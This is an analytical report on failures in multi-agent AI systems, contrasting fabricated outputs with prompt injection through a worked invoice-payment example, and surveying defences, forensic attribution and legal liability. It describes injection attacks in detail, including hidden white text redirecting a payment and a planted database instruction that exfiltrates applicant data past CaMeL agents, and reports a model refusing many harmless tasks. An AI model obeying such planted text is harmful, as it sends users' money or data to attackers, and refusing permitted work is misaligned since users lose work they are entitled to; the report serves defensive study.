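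Here one model made up a package name, which reached other agents in a copied file, and they acted on it. The agents had authority to download and run code, and evidently nobody confirmed that the package was real. No loss occurred, because the person who claimed the name meant no harm.

Invented package names also complicate the contrast between hallucination and prompt injection. Unlike a made-up account number, an invented package name that recurs is predictable enough to exploit. If a criminal had registered react-codeshift, the resulting damage would have required both a fabrication and an attacker. The attack still wouldn't have been a prompt injection, because the attacker wouldn't have needed to give any model an instruction.

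### What the incident counts include

Two companies have published larger counts. Cyera, which sells data security software, counts 188 incidents without an attacker. ChatSee attributes fewer than 10% of more than 10,000 failures to hallucination. Both sell products related to the problems they count, so they have a reason to make those problems look common. Their figures measure different things, and neither measures how often a fabrication passes from one agent to another and causes a loss.

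Cyera's 188 incidents without an attacker are evidence that AI systems can do damage without help from an outsider. They aren't a count of harmful fabrications, because such an incident needn't involve a false statement. The deletion of the PocketOS database would qualify whether the agent had made something up or had just been given too much power. The figure also doesn't give a rate, because there is no matching total of systems or tasks.

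ChatSee's figure is a share of failures, not of losses. A failed task may only waste a user's time, while a single invented number in a contract could be expensive. Ten per cent of 10,000 is 1,000, so the finding is compatible with hundreds of hallucinations.

Both figures include only failures that somebody noticed and classified. A plausible false number can be harder to notice than a crash or an unfinished task, especially after several agents have worked on it, as in Singh and Pawar's chain. Hallucinations are therefore probably under-represented among recorded failures. Reviewers may also classify the same failure differently. When an agent calls the wrong tool because it has invented a customer's request, one reviewer might record a tool error and another a hallucination.

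None of the cases described here is a public loss in which one agent clearly invented a fact and another agent acted on it. The Grok and Bankr transfer involved two AI systems and a real loss, but an attacker wrote the instruction. The intelligence report was probably fabricated, but people stopped the operation in time. Agents apparently acted on the invented package name, but this caused no known harm.

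Such losses may still happen without becoming public. Outsiders could follow the Grok transfer because it took place on a public social network and a public blockchain. A manufacturer whose agents paid the wrong amount would have little reason to announce it, and might blame a data entry error without checking for a hallucination.

Many payments based on fabricated details would also cause no lasting loss. A bank would reject or return a transfer to an account that doesn't exist, and a supplier that received too much could refund the excess or deduct it from the next bill. Money sent to an attacker's account is much harder to recover. So even if fabricated payment details were more common than injected ones, the injected ones could still cause most of the losses.

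## Which checks stop fabrications and which stop injections

A check in a chain of agents can test whether a claim is true, where text came from, or what an agent is about to do. With the $48,000 invoice, a check that catches the made-up account number in version A may miss the planted one in version B.

### Comparing a claim with a source

A truth check compares an agent's statement with evidence from outside that agent. Singh and Pawar's boundary gates and Xie and colleagues' claim tracker both do this. Searching the invoice file for the account number would catch version A but not version B, because the hidden text in version B contains the number.

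Checking against an image of the page would defeat this trick, since white text on a white background doesn't show. If the attacker had changed the printed number instead, the check would have to compare it with the supplier's earlier payments, and that would work only if the attacker can't edit those records.

### Handoffs that pass data instead of prose

Truth checks are easier to automate when agents exchange named fields instead of paragraphs. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system in which a planning agent names every field that one agent must pass to the next. The planner also writes pass-or-fail tests for each step, as short Python programs or as instructions for a language model. An agent that fails gets up to three attempts before the planner makes a new plan.

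With GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller gpt-4o-mini doing the work, VeriMAP solved 41.2% of a set of olympiad maths problems, compared with 29.0% for a similar system with a general-purpose verifier. But VeriMAP's tests still passed most of the remaining wrong answers. On the olympiad problems, 58.8% of all final answers were wrong, and 55.4% were wrong but passed the tests. On a set of school maths problems, both figures were 6.4%, so the tests apparently passed every wrong answer. The planner has to write its tests without knowing the right answer. For the invoice, it might check that the account number has the correct number of digits, which would be true of either account.

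*CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lets agents work on live data objects in a running Python program, so an agent can refer to a table by name without retyping it. If Singh and Pawar's researcher had passed on Boeing's accounts this way, the writer could still have looked up the original cost figure. CaveAgent improved single-agent results in 11 of 12 benchmark settings, but Ran and colleagues give only examples of sharing between agents and leave measuring it to future work.

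Agents that pass data on exactly also pass on its errors, such as a wrong account number. A strict format restricts injections, because a field for digits can't hold a paragraph of self-copying instructions, but it can still hold an account number planted by an attacker.

### Tracking where text came from

Origin checks usually rely on information-flow control, in which software attaches a label to each piece of data and limits what a program may do with it. If a program calculates z from x and y, then z gets the labels of both:

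label(z) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

An amount from an untrusted invoice therefore stays untrusted after the program converts it at a trusted exchange rate.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to agents. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes a division of labour between two language models. One plans the work from the user's request, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a clerk asks such a system to pay an invoice:

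1. The planner writes a short program that opens the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and sends the money. It does this before anyone opens the file.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, opens the invoice and labels its contents as untrusted.
3. The reading model extracts the amount and account number. The interpreter stores them as labelled variables, which the planner doesn't see.
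4. Before sending the money, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policy. The policy might forbid payments to an account number that came from an untrusted file.

If the hidden text contained an instruction to make a second payment, nothing would happen, because the planner's program has no such step. An injection that reaches the reading model can only change the value of a variable, but that is enough for version B.

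The outcome then depends on the policy in step 4. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient address as an example of what CaMeL can block. A strict policy would stop the payment to the attacker's account, but it would also stop a payment to the supplier's real account, because both account numbers come from the same file and have the same label. If the manufacturer relaxes the policy so that it can pay its invoices, the policy will also allow the payment to the attacker.

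Version A is handled the same way, because the invented number inherits the invoice's untrusted label. A strict policy blocks the payment by accident, and a relaxed one allows it. If the planner itself invented an account number and wrote it into the program, even the strict policy would allow the payment, because the number would have no untrusted label. It would be better for the program to take the account number from the manufacturer's own supplier records and only the amount from the invoice. That would stop both versions, though an attacker or a model error could still change the amount.

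### What the labels cost

Strict policies prevent a lot of legitimate work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of resistance to injection. With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other defences, but that overstates its performance on banking tasks with the policies on.

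Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 36 of the 48 runs while enforcing its policies. It runs in a programming language whose labelling rules they proved sound with the proof checker Lean. Randori can also "endorse" an untrusted value, approving it for a use the policy would otherwise forbid. It decides on endorsements while writing its program, before any outside text can influence it. The 48 runs cover only 16 tasks, so small differences between these scores mean little.

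Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Both attacks are very close to version B. Garby and colleagues consider such attacks beyond the scope of information-flow control, which seems right, because the user told the agent to do what the file said and labels can't show that the file names the wrong payee.

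### Why protecting each agent isn't enough

CaMeL protects a single agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a job applicant database to email the data to an outside address. They then asked the orchestrator to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The database agent and the orchestrator both handled the database text as untrusted data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treats everything in a request as the user's own words. The notification agent messaged Julie and also emailed the data to the outside address.

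Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each handoff into a message that the next planner reads and variables that it can use but not see. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the message.

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any of the five models tested on a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator delegates to two to four specialist agents. The average attack success rate was 0.2% when each agent had only its own CaMeL protection and 12.9% with no CaMeL.

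| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

The task columns cover runs without attacks, and Fable 5's figures exclude the 52 of 97 harmless tasks that it refused. Two older models account for almost all of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell by about 21 points with the protection, although the attacks had never worked on it without the protection. The protection may still be useful because real attackers can adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues also turned off the policies on data, so the results provide little evidence about planted values such as the account number in version B.

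Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned similar data instead. Because the orchestrator's program was already written, the program could continue with the wrong data. Hiding data from the planner protects it from injections but also prevents it from noticing a bad answer.

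CaMeL is also much slower than simpler filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), partly because it writes longer programs. Its guarantee holds only if its interpreter works correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can lose track of a label when a condition causes the program to skip a step, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL has the same flaw.

### Four controls in a six-agent system

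Companies can also combine several weaker controls. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested 14 attack routes on a system that analyses financial documents. Its six agents were an orchestrator and specialists in retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Paul and Nandy wrote 50 attacks for each route, ran them with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported each route's highest success rate. At first, the agents' only protection was instructions in their prompts.

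Paul and Nandy then added four controls:

- **Message signing** attaches a cryptographic signature to each message, with a record of which agents contributed to it. Agents set aside unsigned messages.
- **Sanitising** checks everything that enters or leaves an agent for the expected format, excessive length and text that looks like an instruction.
- **Restricted tools** give each agent access only to the tools its role requires, which the surrounding software enforces.
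- **Anomaly detection** looks for unusual patterns in who sends messages to whom.

| Where the attack works | Routes | Success with prompts only | Best single control | Success with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | Sanitising (8.4%) | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | Sanitising (9.5%) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | Signing (2.8%) | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | Anomaly detection (4.5%) | 3.4% |

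Restricted tools stopped every attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, though they aren't the best control in any row. Paul and Nandy report that the four controls together reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The attacks that still succeeded used structures new to the sanitiser or hid instructions in formats it didn't flag.

The exact numbers should be treated with some caution. Weighting the last column by the number of routes gives 3.2%, not 4.2%. The individual rates don't fit the stated number of attacks either, since 4.6% of 200 attacks would be 9.2 successes. Paul and Nandy also refined their attacks to get past the prompts, not the new controls. They cite a review in which adaptive attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

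The result for message signing is the hardest to explain. A signature can expose a forged message, but an agent that has followed an injection will sign its output as usual. In version B, the reader agent would send the attacker's account number with a valid signature. The payment agent would use only the tools its role allows, and the messages would follow their normal path. Of the four checks, only sanitising has a good chance of stopping version B, because it could catch the hidden instruction as the invoice arrives. None of the four would stop version A unless the invented number had the wrong format.

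The controls add only 225 milliseconds to a 4.8-second job with 15 messages. False alarms may matter more, because the sanitiser wrongly flags 2.3% of what it checks. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 29% of clean 15-message jobs would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977^15).

### Limiting the action

Spending caps, lists of approved payees and human confirmation apply just before the money moves, so they can work even if nobody knows what went wrong earlier. A list that pairs each supplier with its known account would stop both versions of the invoice payment. A cap of $10,000 per payment would stop them too, but it would also hold up the correct payment of $48,000. The daily total would also need a limit, or an agent could send the money in five parts.

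A signed mandate, which records what a user has authorised an agent to pay, can also set such limits. How well any of these limits works depends on who can change it. If the records agent can update a supplier's bank details because an invoice says so, an attacker can get onto the approved list before the payment. Someone should therefore confirm changes by calling a phone number the company already has.

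Approved recipients can also receive things they shouldn't. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Injected text in a vendor's note causes the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send. The file name looks ordinary, and a check of the recipient finds nothing wrong because the auditor is on the approved list. A recipient check would also miss a fabricated amount on a payment to the right supplier.

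### Whether people read what they approve

Human confirmation is the most flexible action check, but people who see too many requests stop reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment that replaced one request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

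An automated check that Anthropic was promoting blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no systems of their own at risk, so a finance clerk may well be more careful. Still, the decline over a session suggests that a manufacturer should ask its clerk about only a few unusual payments. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of its agent's plans and 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to one step.

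Many users avoid approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions were approved automatically.

How well rules set in advance work depends on which rules people choose. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on every action approved 40% of the excessive ones. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. The share of excessive actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower in this group, because 81% of its rules were "ask" and people then approved two-thirds of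 the excessive actions they saw. The "never" rules blocked every action they covered. A rule that blocks all payments to unknown accounts is therefore safer than one that lets a tired clerk approve them.

Better information also helps reviewers reject unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests in four formats. People approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action. They approved 32.5% when they saw the user's original restriction and a complete log of events, and 24.2% when they saw a summary that linked the relevant events to the action. The difference between the log and the summary could be due to chance. With the summary, people also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests and took a median of 33 seconds to decide, compared with 16 seconds with the short description.

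The manufacturer's clerk would need to see the account on file next to the proposed one. Knowing where the number came from wouldn't be enough, since it appears to come from the invoice in both versions.

The table shows how each defence would handle the two versions.

| Defence | Version A: made-up account | Version B: planted account | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the number with the invoice file | Stops it | Can let it through | Trusts the file |
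| Compare it with approved accounts on record | Stops it | Stops it | New suppliers and altered records |
| CaMeL with a strict policy | Usually stops it | Stops it | Blocks correct invoice payments too |
| CaMeL with a relaxed policy | Lets it through | Lets it through, but blocks extra actions | Slower, with fewer tasks completed |
| Sanitising at each handoff | Lets it through | May catch the hidden text | New wording and false alarms |
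| Structured fields alone | Lets it through | Lets it through | Preserve errors exactly |
| Spending cap | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Delays large payments |
| Human confirmation | Depends on the reviewer | Depends on the reviewer | Slow, and attention fades |

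## Finding out which agent and which failure caused a loss

The manufacturer may try to recover its $48,000 from the company that provided the reader agent. In version A, the agent invented the account number, so the manufacturer can argue that the product was defective. In version B, the provider can blame a criminal, and the two sides would then dispute whether the agent should have ignored the hidden instruction. Both arguments need evidence of the cause, which the payment record doesn't provide because it is the same in both versions.

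It may also be unclear which agent went wrong. In a blog post on liability for multi-agent systems, Srinivasan argues that without a record of what each agent passed to the next, a claimant has almost no way to show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault.

### What an investigator would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) advises companies to keep the complete inputs and outputs of every component of an agent. These include outside content, such as web pages, and any reasoning the model wrote before it acted. An investigator also needs the exact version and settings of the model, and the state of its tools before and after the incident.

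Public accounts of an incident usually leave out which failure caused it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. The public notices described the attack, but outsiders couldn't tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or recognized that they weren't and followed them anyway.

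For the invoice, the most useful evidence is the file as the reader agent received it, together with the text that the software extracted from it.

| Evidence | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Account on the printed page | Ends in 4471 | Ends in 4471 |
| Text extracted for the reader agent | Only the 4471 account | The 4471 account and an instruction to use 9026 |
| Reader agent's output and all later handoffs | Ends in 9026 | Ends in 9026 |
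| Result of running the same file again | Probably 4471 | 9026 at least some of the time |
| Result of running it without the hidden text | No hidden text to remove | Probably 4471 |

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a more automatic kind of record, which shows whether each value in a tool call came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. Such a record would link the account number to the untrusted invoice in version B and to nothing in version A. But it has to go back as far as the reader agent, because the payment agent got the number from the orchestrator.

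Records of early handoffs are especially valuable for tracing errors. In Singh and Pawar's financial chain, the detectors caught 10.7% of the planted errors in the researcher agent's output and missed the same errors at every later stage. An investigator with only the final report would have had little chance of finding where those errors began.

The bank may also have useful evidence. Outside this simplified example, a made-up account number would almost never belong to a thief. So if the account holder withdraws the money at once, an attack is the more likely explanation, even if the invoice file is gone.

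### Evidence that disappears

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it disappears. The full text the model had as input when it made its decision is among the first to go, and is usually lost with the request unless someone logged it. The model's weights and training data last longest, but they usually stay with the provider. The company that suffers the loss may therefore be unable to get the evidence that best explains it.

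Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the example of a fictional financial adviser whose AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can link the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The adviser's firm has the logs but not the model, and reaches a finding with medium confidence. A regulator that sees only the outputs can show that the assistant behaved badly, but can't tell whether the cause was in the model or its inputs. By then the provider has also updated the model. They therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable record that links an output to the model version, settings and retrieved content that produced it.

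Even good logs may be deleted before anyone investigates a loss. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing. A supplier might easily wait more than 30 days before asking about an unpaid invoice. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but software that pays invoices may well fall outside that category.

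### How each failure can pass for the other

If the manufacturer deletes invoices after processing them and keeps only the agents' messages, Version B looks like a hallucination, because in the log a reader agent reports an account number that the supplier has never used. The same can happen with a web page, because the attacker can restore the original text once an agent has read it. The post that started the Grok and Bankr transfer has also disappeared, although Grok's public reply survived.

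A fabrication can also look like an injection. An orchestrator might tell the records agent to change a supplier's bank details "as the supplier requested" when nobody made such a request. If the record of incoming messages is incomplete, an investigator could reasonably suspect that an outsider planted the request and later removed it.

This makes fabrication harder to prove. An investigator can establish an injection by finding the planted text, but establishing a fabrication means ruling out planted text, which requires a complete record of what the agent read. Gaps in that record help whichever party would rather blame an injection. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that the randomness of models can give an attacker plausible deniability.

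Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, describe an analyst investigating why GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research reports, gave a user incorrect information. The analyst suspects a hallucination, a manipulated web page, or false content planted in the user's knowledge base. The log they describe contains the task, the research plan, the addresses of the web pages and the requests to the model's provider. Cai and colleagues say this log is enough to rule out the first two explanations. But an address doesn't show what a page contained when the agent read it, so many investigators with a log like this would have to leave all three open.

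Even after an analyst concludes that the false content came from the knowledge base, it might have entered at any of 1,518 places in the program's code. Cai and colleagues' tool, Origin, identified the right place in all eight attacks they tested. Because Origin is designed for investigating attacks, it helps most once someone has ruled out a hallucination. It also covers only applications that follow a fixed sequence of steps.

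### Software that names the agent and the step

Failure attribution means working out which agent, at which step, caused a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive error in each log, which the paper defines as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The experts were initially unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

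GPT-4o was most accurate at naming the responsible agent when it read the whole log at once. It was most accurate at finding the faulty step when it read one step at a time, but even then it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. It was more useful for spotting patterns across many failures, such as which agent in a system makes decisive errors most often. Those patterns help engineers, but settling a dispute over one payment requires knowing which agent and step went wrong in that payment.

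The labels also have problems. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues found a software crash in 26 of the 58 logs from the benchmark's one hand-built system. In 25 of those runs, the final answer came from the surrounding software, but the labels attribute each failure to an agent.

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a similar benchmark for hallucinations. It has 693 runs, 443 of which contain a hallucination, and human annotators marked the step where each hallucination began. Finding that step was hardest when the error involved a tool, such as a wrong value in a request. Five leading commercial models averaged 11.6% accuracy on those cases. Longer runs were also harder. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more.

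These scores probably understate the models' performance on ordinary failures, because the researchers removed runs on which four AI judges agreed. But the models were also poor at detecting whether a run contained a hallucination at all. GPT-5 was right 70.6% of the time, compared with 63.9% for always answering "yes".

Later methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects, and a model uses these traces to choose the decisive error.

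| Benchmark | Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | GPT-4o, whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Who&When | GPT-4o, one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| AgentHallu | Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole log at once | Not measured | 41.1% |
| AgentHallu | GPT-5, one step at a time | Not measured | 42.7% |
| Who&When | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

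Most of DeFA's improvement on Who&When seems to come from the method, since GLM-5.2 found only 17.9% of the faulty steps when it simply read the whole log. The 80.3% on Who&When Pro is less impressive than it looks because researchers created that benchmark's 12,326 failures by planting one error in each of many successful runs (*ReCast*, 2026). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the planting can leave clues. For one of the agent systems, choosing the last step with any recorded reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. The 52.7%, which means the tool picks the wrong step almost half the time, is therefore a better guide to real incidents.

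DeFA was much worse at naming the kind of error, getting 34–41% right depending on the model. *VERSE* (2026) reports the opposite, that reading a log reveals the kind of failure far more reliably than its location. The two tests use different faults and categories, so they don't show which is easier to identify.

Even software with a perfect score on these benchmarks wouldn't show the manufacturer whether there had been an attacker. For both invoices, the decisive error is the reader agent's extract, because replacing 9026 with 4471 at that step would have sent the money to the supplier. The software would therefore correctly identify the same agent and step in both cases.

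### Tracing an output to planted text

Other tools examine what the agent read. *TracLLM* (2025) divides the material into 100-word passages and looks for those responsible for the output. One way to measure a passage's influence is to delete it and see how much less likely the output becomes. *AttnTrace* (2025) applies a related method to an 18,350-word research paper that GPT-4o-mini had strongly recommended. The paper contained hidden text demanding a positive review. The tool ranked the passages in 36 seconds and put the one with the hidden text first.

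*PIShield* (2025) points out that such tools depend on someone first detecting that malicious text influenced the output. A ranking always puts some passage first, even without an attack. For version A, the top passage might be the printed bank details. An investigator would find nothing suspicious there, which would be some evidence of a fabrication.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a suspicious action instead, such as a deleted file. The software goes back to the user's last request before the action and works out which tool calls that request would justify. It then traces the unjustified calls to the outside content that prompted them. In tests on logs of successful attacks mixed with 9,000 harmless tool calls, it found the injection's entry point 94.17% of the time.

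The test didn't mix those attacks with fabrications that had caused the same harm, so the 94.17% doesn't show how well AgentTracer would tell version A from version B. The software also needs logs of the agent's reasoning and of every tool result, and it might miss version B, where the payment is justified and only the destination is wrong.

Tracing gets harder when agents reword what they read. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that conventional tracking follows data as a program copies it, whereas an agent may summarise or translate planted text. The text may also affect a choice without appearing in the output, as when an email marked "urgent" causes an agent to skip a check. An account number is easier to trace because agents copy it exactly.

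### Running the incident again

If the manufacturer still has the invoice, it can give the file to the reader agent again. One correct result proves little, since both failures are partly random. Gruber and Hilgert (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, based on the files left by OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. OpenClaw keeps detailed transcripts of its messages, reasoning and tool calls, but the same input may not produce the same records twice.

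A better test compares many runs with the suspected cause and many without it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used this approach to rebuild 96 reported incidents. To test an injection, they replaced the planted text with neutral text of the same length and changed nothing else. Across all replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18–33% of runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1% without it.

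The manufacturer could do the same with the hidden text in version B. If 9026 appears only when the text is present, the case for an injection is very strong. Version A is harder to confirm. The researchers calculate that 30 runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 11%, and a reader agent that invents one account number in 1,000 would almost never do so during the test.

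If a provider has replaced its model since the loss, a rerun that doesn't reproduce the failure may show only that the new model is better. None of the five current models repeated the Grok transfer, but Llama-3.1-8B, an older and weaker model, did.

Replication can also show what could have happened in the original incident, but can't prove what did. News reports are a poor starting point. Wang, Alam and colleagues corrected 76 of 253 incident records and found two that their sources contradicted. One of these said an AI agent had deleted a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and concluded that the cause was human error. When another AI model relabelled 72 incidents that had caused real harm, its labels matched the originals on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases, but on the root cause in only 55.

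### Records that cross company boundaries

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points, according to Srinivasan. A common format lets an investigator follow a task through different companies' software. But a company using it may still not save the full text of what its agents read, or may not keep it long enough. Software that already intercepts every message, like Xie and colleagues' claim tracker, could save much of this text.

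NIST announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity and authentication a research priority. Its concept paper covers how organisations could adapt existing identity standards to agents. Srinivasan considers identity the foundation for the other records, because a log can't lead to the responsible developer if nobody knows who built the agent. But a verified identity, like a message signature, only shows who sent a message. The reader agent is genuine in both versions of the invoice, so verifying its identity wouldn't distinguish them.

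Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol set out how agents and tools from different companies communicate, but each company still decides which records to keep. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early proposal for agent identifiers and activity logs, noted that investigators may have to combine the logs of several agents. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say there is still no standard way for providers to disclose such evidence.

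If an outside firm runs the reader agent, the manufacturer's own log may begin with the extract that already contains the wrong number. The firm holds the text its agent read, and perhaps only the model's provider knows which version was running. The manufacturer would have to request the decisive evidence from the companies it wants to hold responsible. It can reduce this dependence at little expense by saving an unaltered copy of every invoice before sending it to the firm.

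## Legal responsibility for fabricated outputs and for injected ones

A saved invoice can show the manufacturer which version occurred, but not who has to cover the $48,000 loss. Unless a contract or statute settles that, the manufacturer's main claim is likely to be negligence. The manufacturer would have to show that another company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss.

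### Whether the cause should matter

In version A, the provider supplied a reader agent that made up an account number, and the deployer (the company using the agents) relied on the number without checking it. No outsider helped cause the payment, so each company can blame only the other.

In version B, both can blame a criminal for the harm. An outsider's deliberate act, which lawyers call an intervening act, can break the chain of causation between one party's carelessness and another's loss, and the careless party then owes nothing.

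Courts generally reject that argument when the outsider did exactly what the defendant should have guarded against. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and took jewellery, and the Court of Appeal held the decorator liable.

The same reasoning probably applies to hidden text in an invoice. Prompt injection is a well-known risk, so a company selling an invoice-reading agent in 2026 can hardly call the attack unforeseeable. But foreseeability creates only a duty to take reasonable precautions, and even a careful provider may fail to stop an occasional attack.

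So the dispute in version B would mostly be about precautions. Version A leads to a similar dispute, because no provider can eliminate hallucinations either. A court might ask how the provider tested the agent's accuracy in version A, and how it isolated or filtered text from strangers in version B.

The opposing view is that an injured outsider should receive full compensation whether the harmful output was fabricated or injected, and that the cause should matter only when the companies divide the cost. Suppose a pharmacy's agents read a prescription and pass on ten times the right dose. The patient had no control over the agents, and the injury is the same whether the agent that read the prescription made up the dose or followed hidden text in it.

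Under joint and several liability in US law, a victim can claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties. Gabison and Xian write that courts use this rule when they can't separate the causes of a harm. Courts could instead divide the loss according to each company's contribution, but they tend to avoid this because the contributions are hard to estimate.

The two views differ most over who covers the attacker's share of the damages. An attacker deserves most of the blame for an injection, but victims can rarely find one who can pay. If the companies are jointly liable, they have to cover that share, but if each pays only for its own fault, the patient goes without it.

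### Rulings on false statements by chatbots

No court appears to have decided who pays when one company's agent acts on another's false or injected output. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports a June analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which found that such cases had not fully arrived. A US court blocked Perplexity's shopping agent in March 2026, but that dispute was about whether the agent could enter Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission. The closest rulings on false output involve single chatbots and no known attacker.

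The best-known case on fabricated outputs is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. According to its answer, customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. But the answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused to give a partial refund.

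The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. It had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Later accounts often attribute those words to the airline.

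*Moffatt* held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's error but leaves open whether the cause of such an error matters. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal never considered how the error arose. The airline also didn't show what care it had taken, and a company with records of careful testing might have a stronger defense. As a small-claims ruling, *Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts.

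A German court reached a similar result in May 2026. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot gave its two managing directors specialist titles they didn't hold. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop the false claims. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. It also allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling isn't final. The case didn't concern compensation. DLA Piper had found no similar US decision by June.

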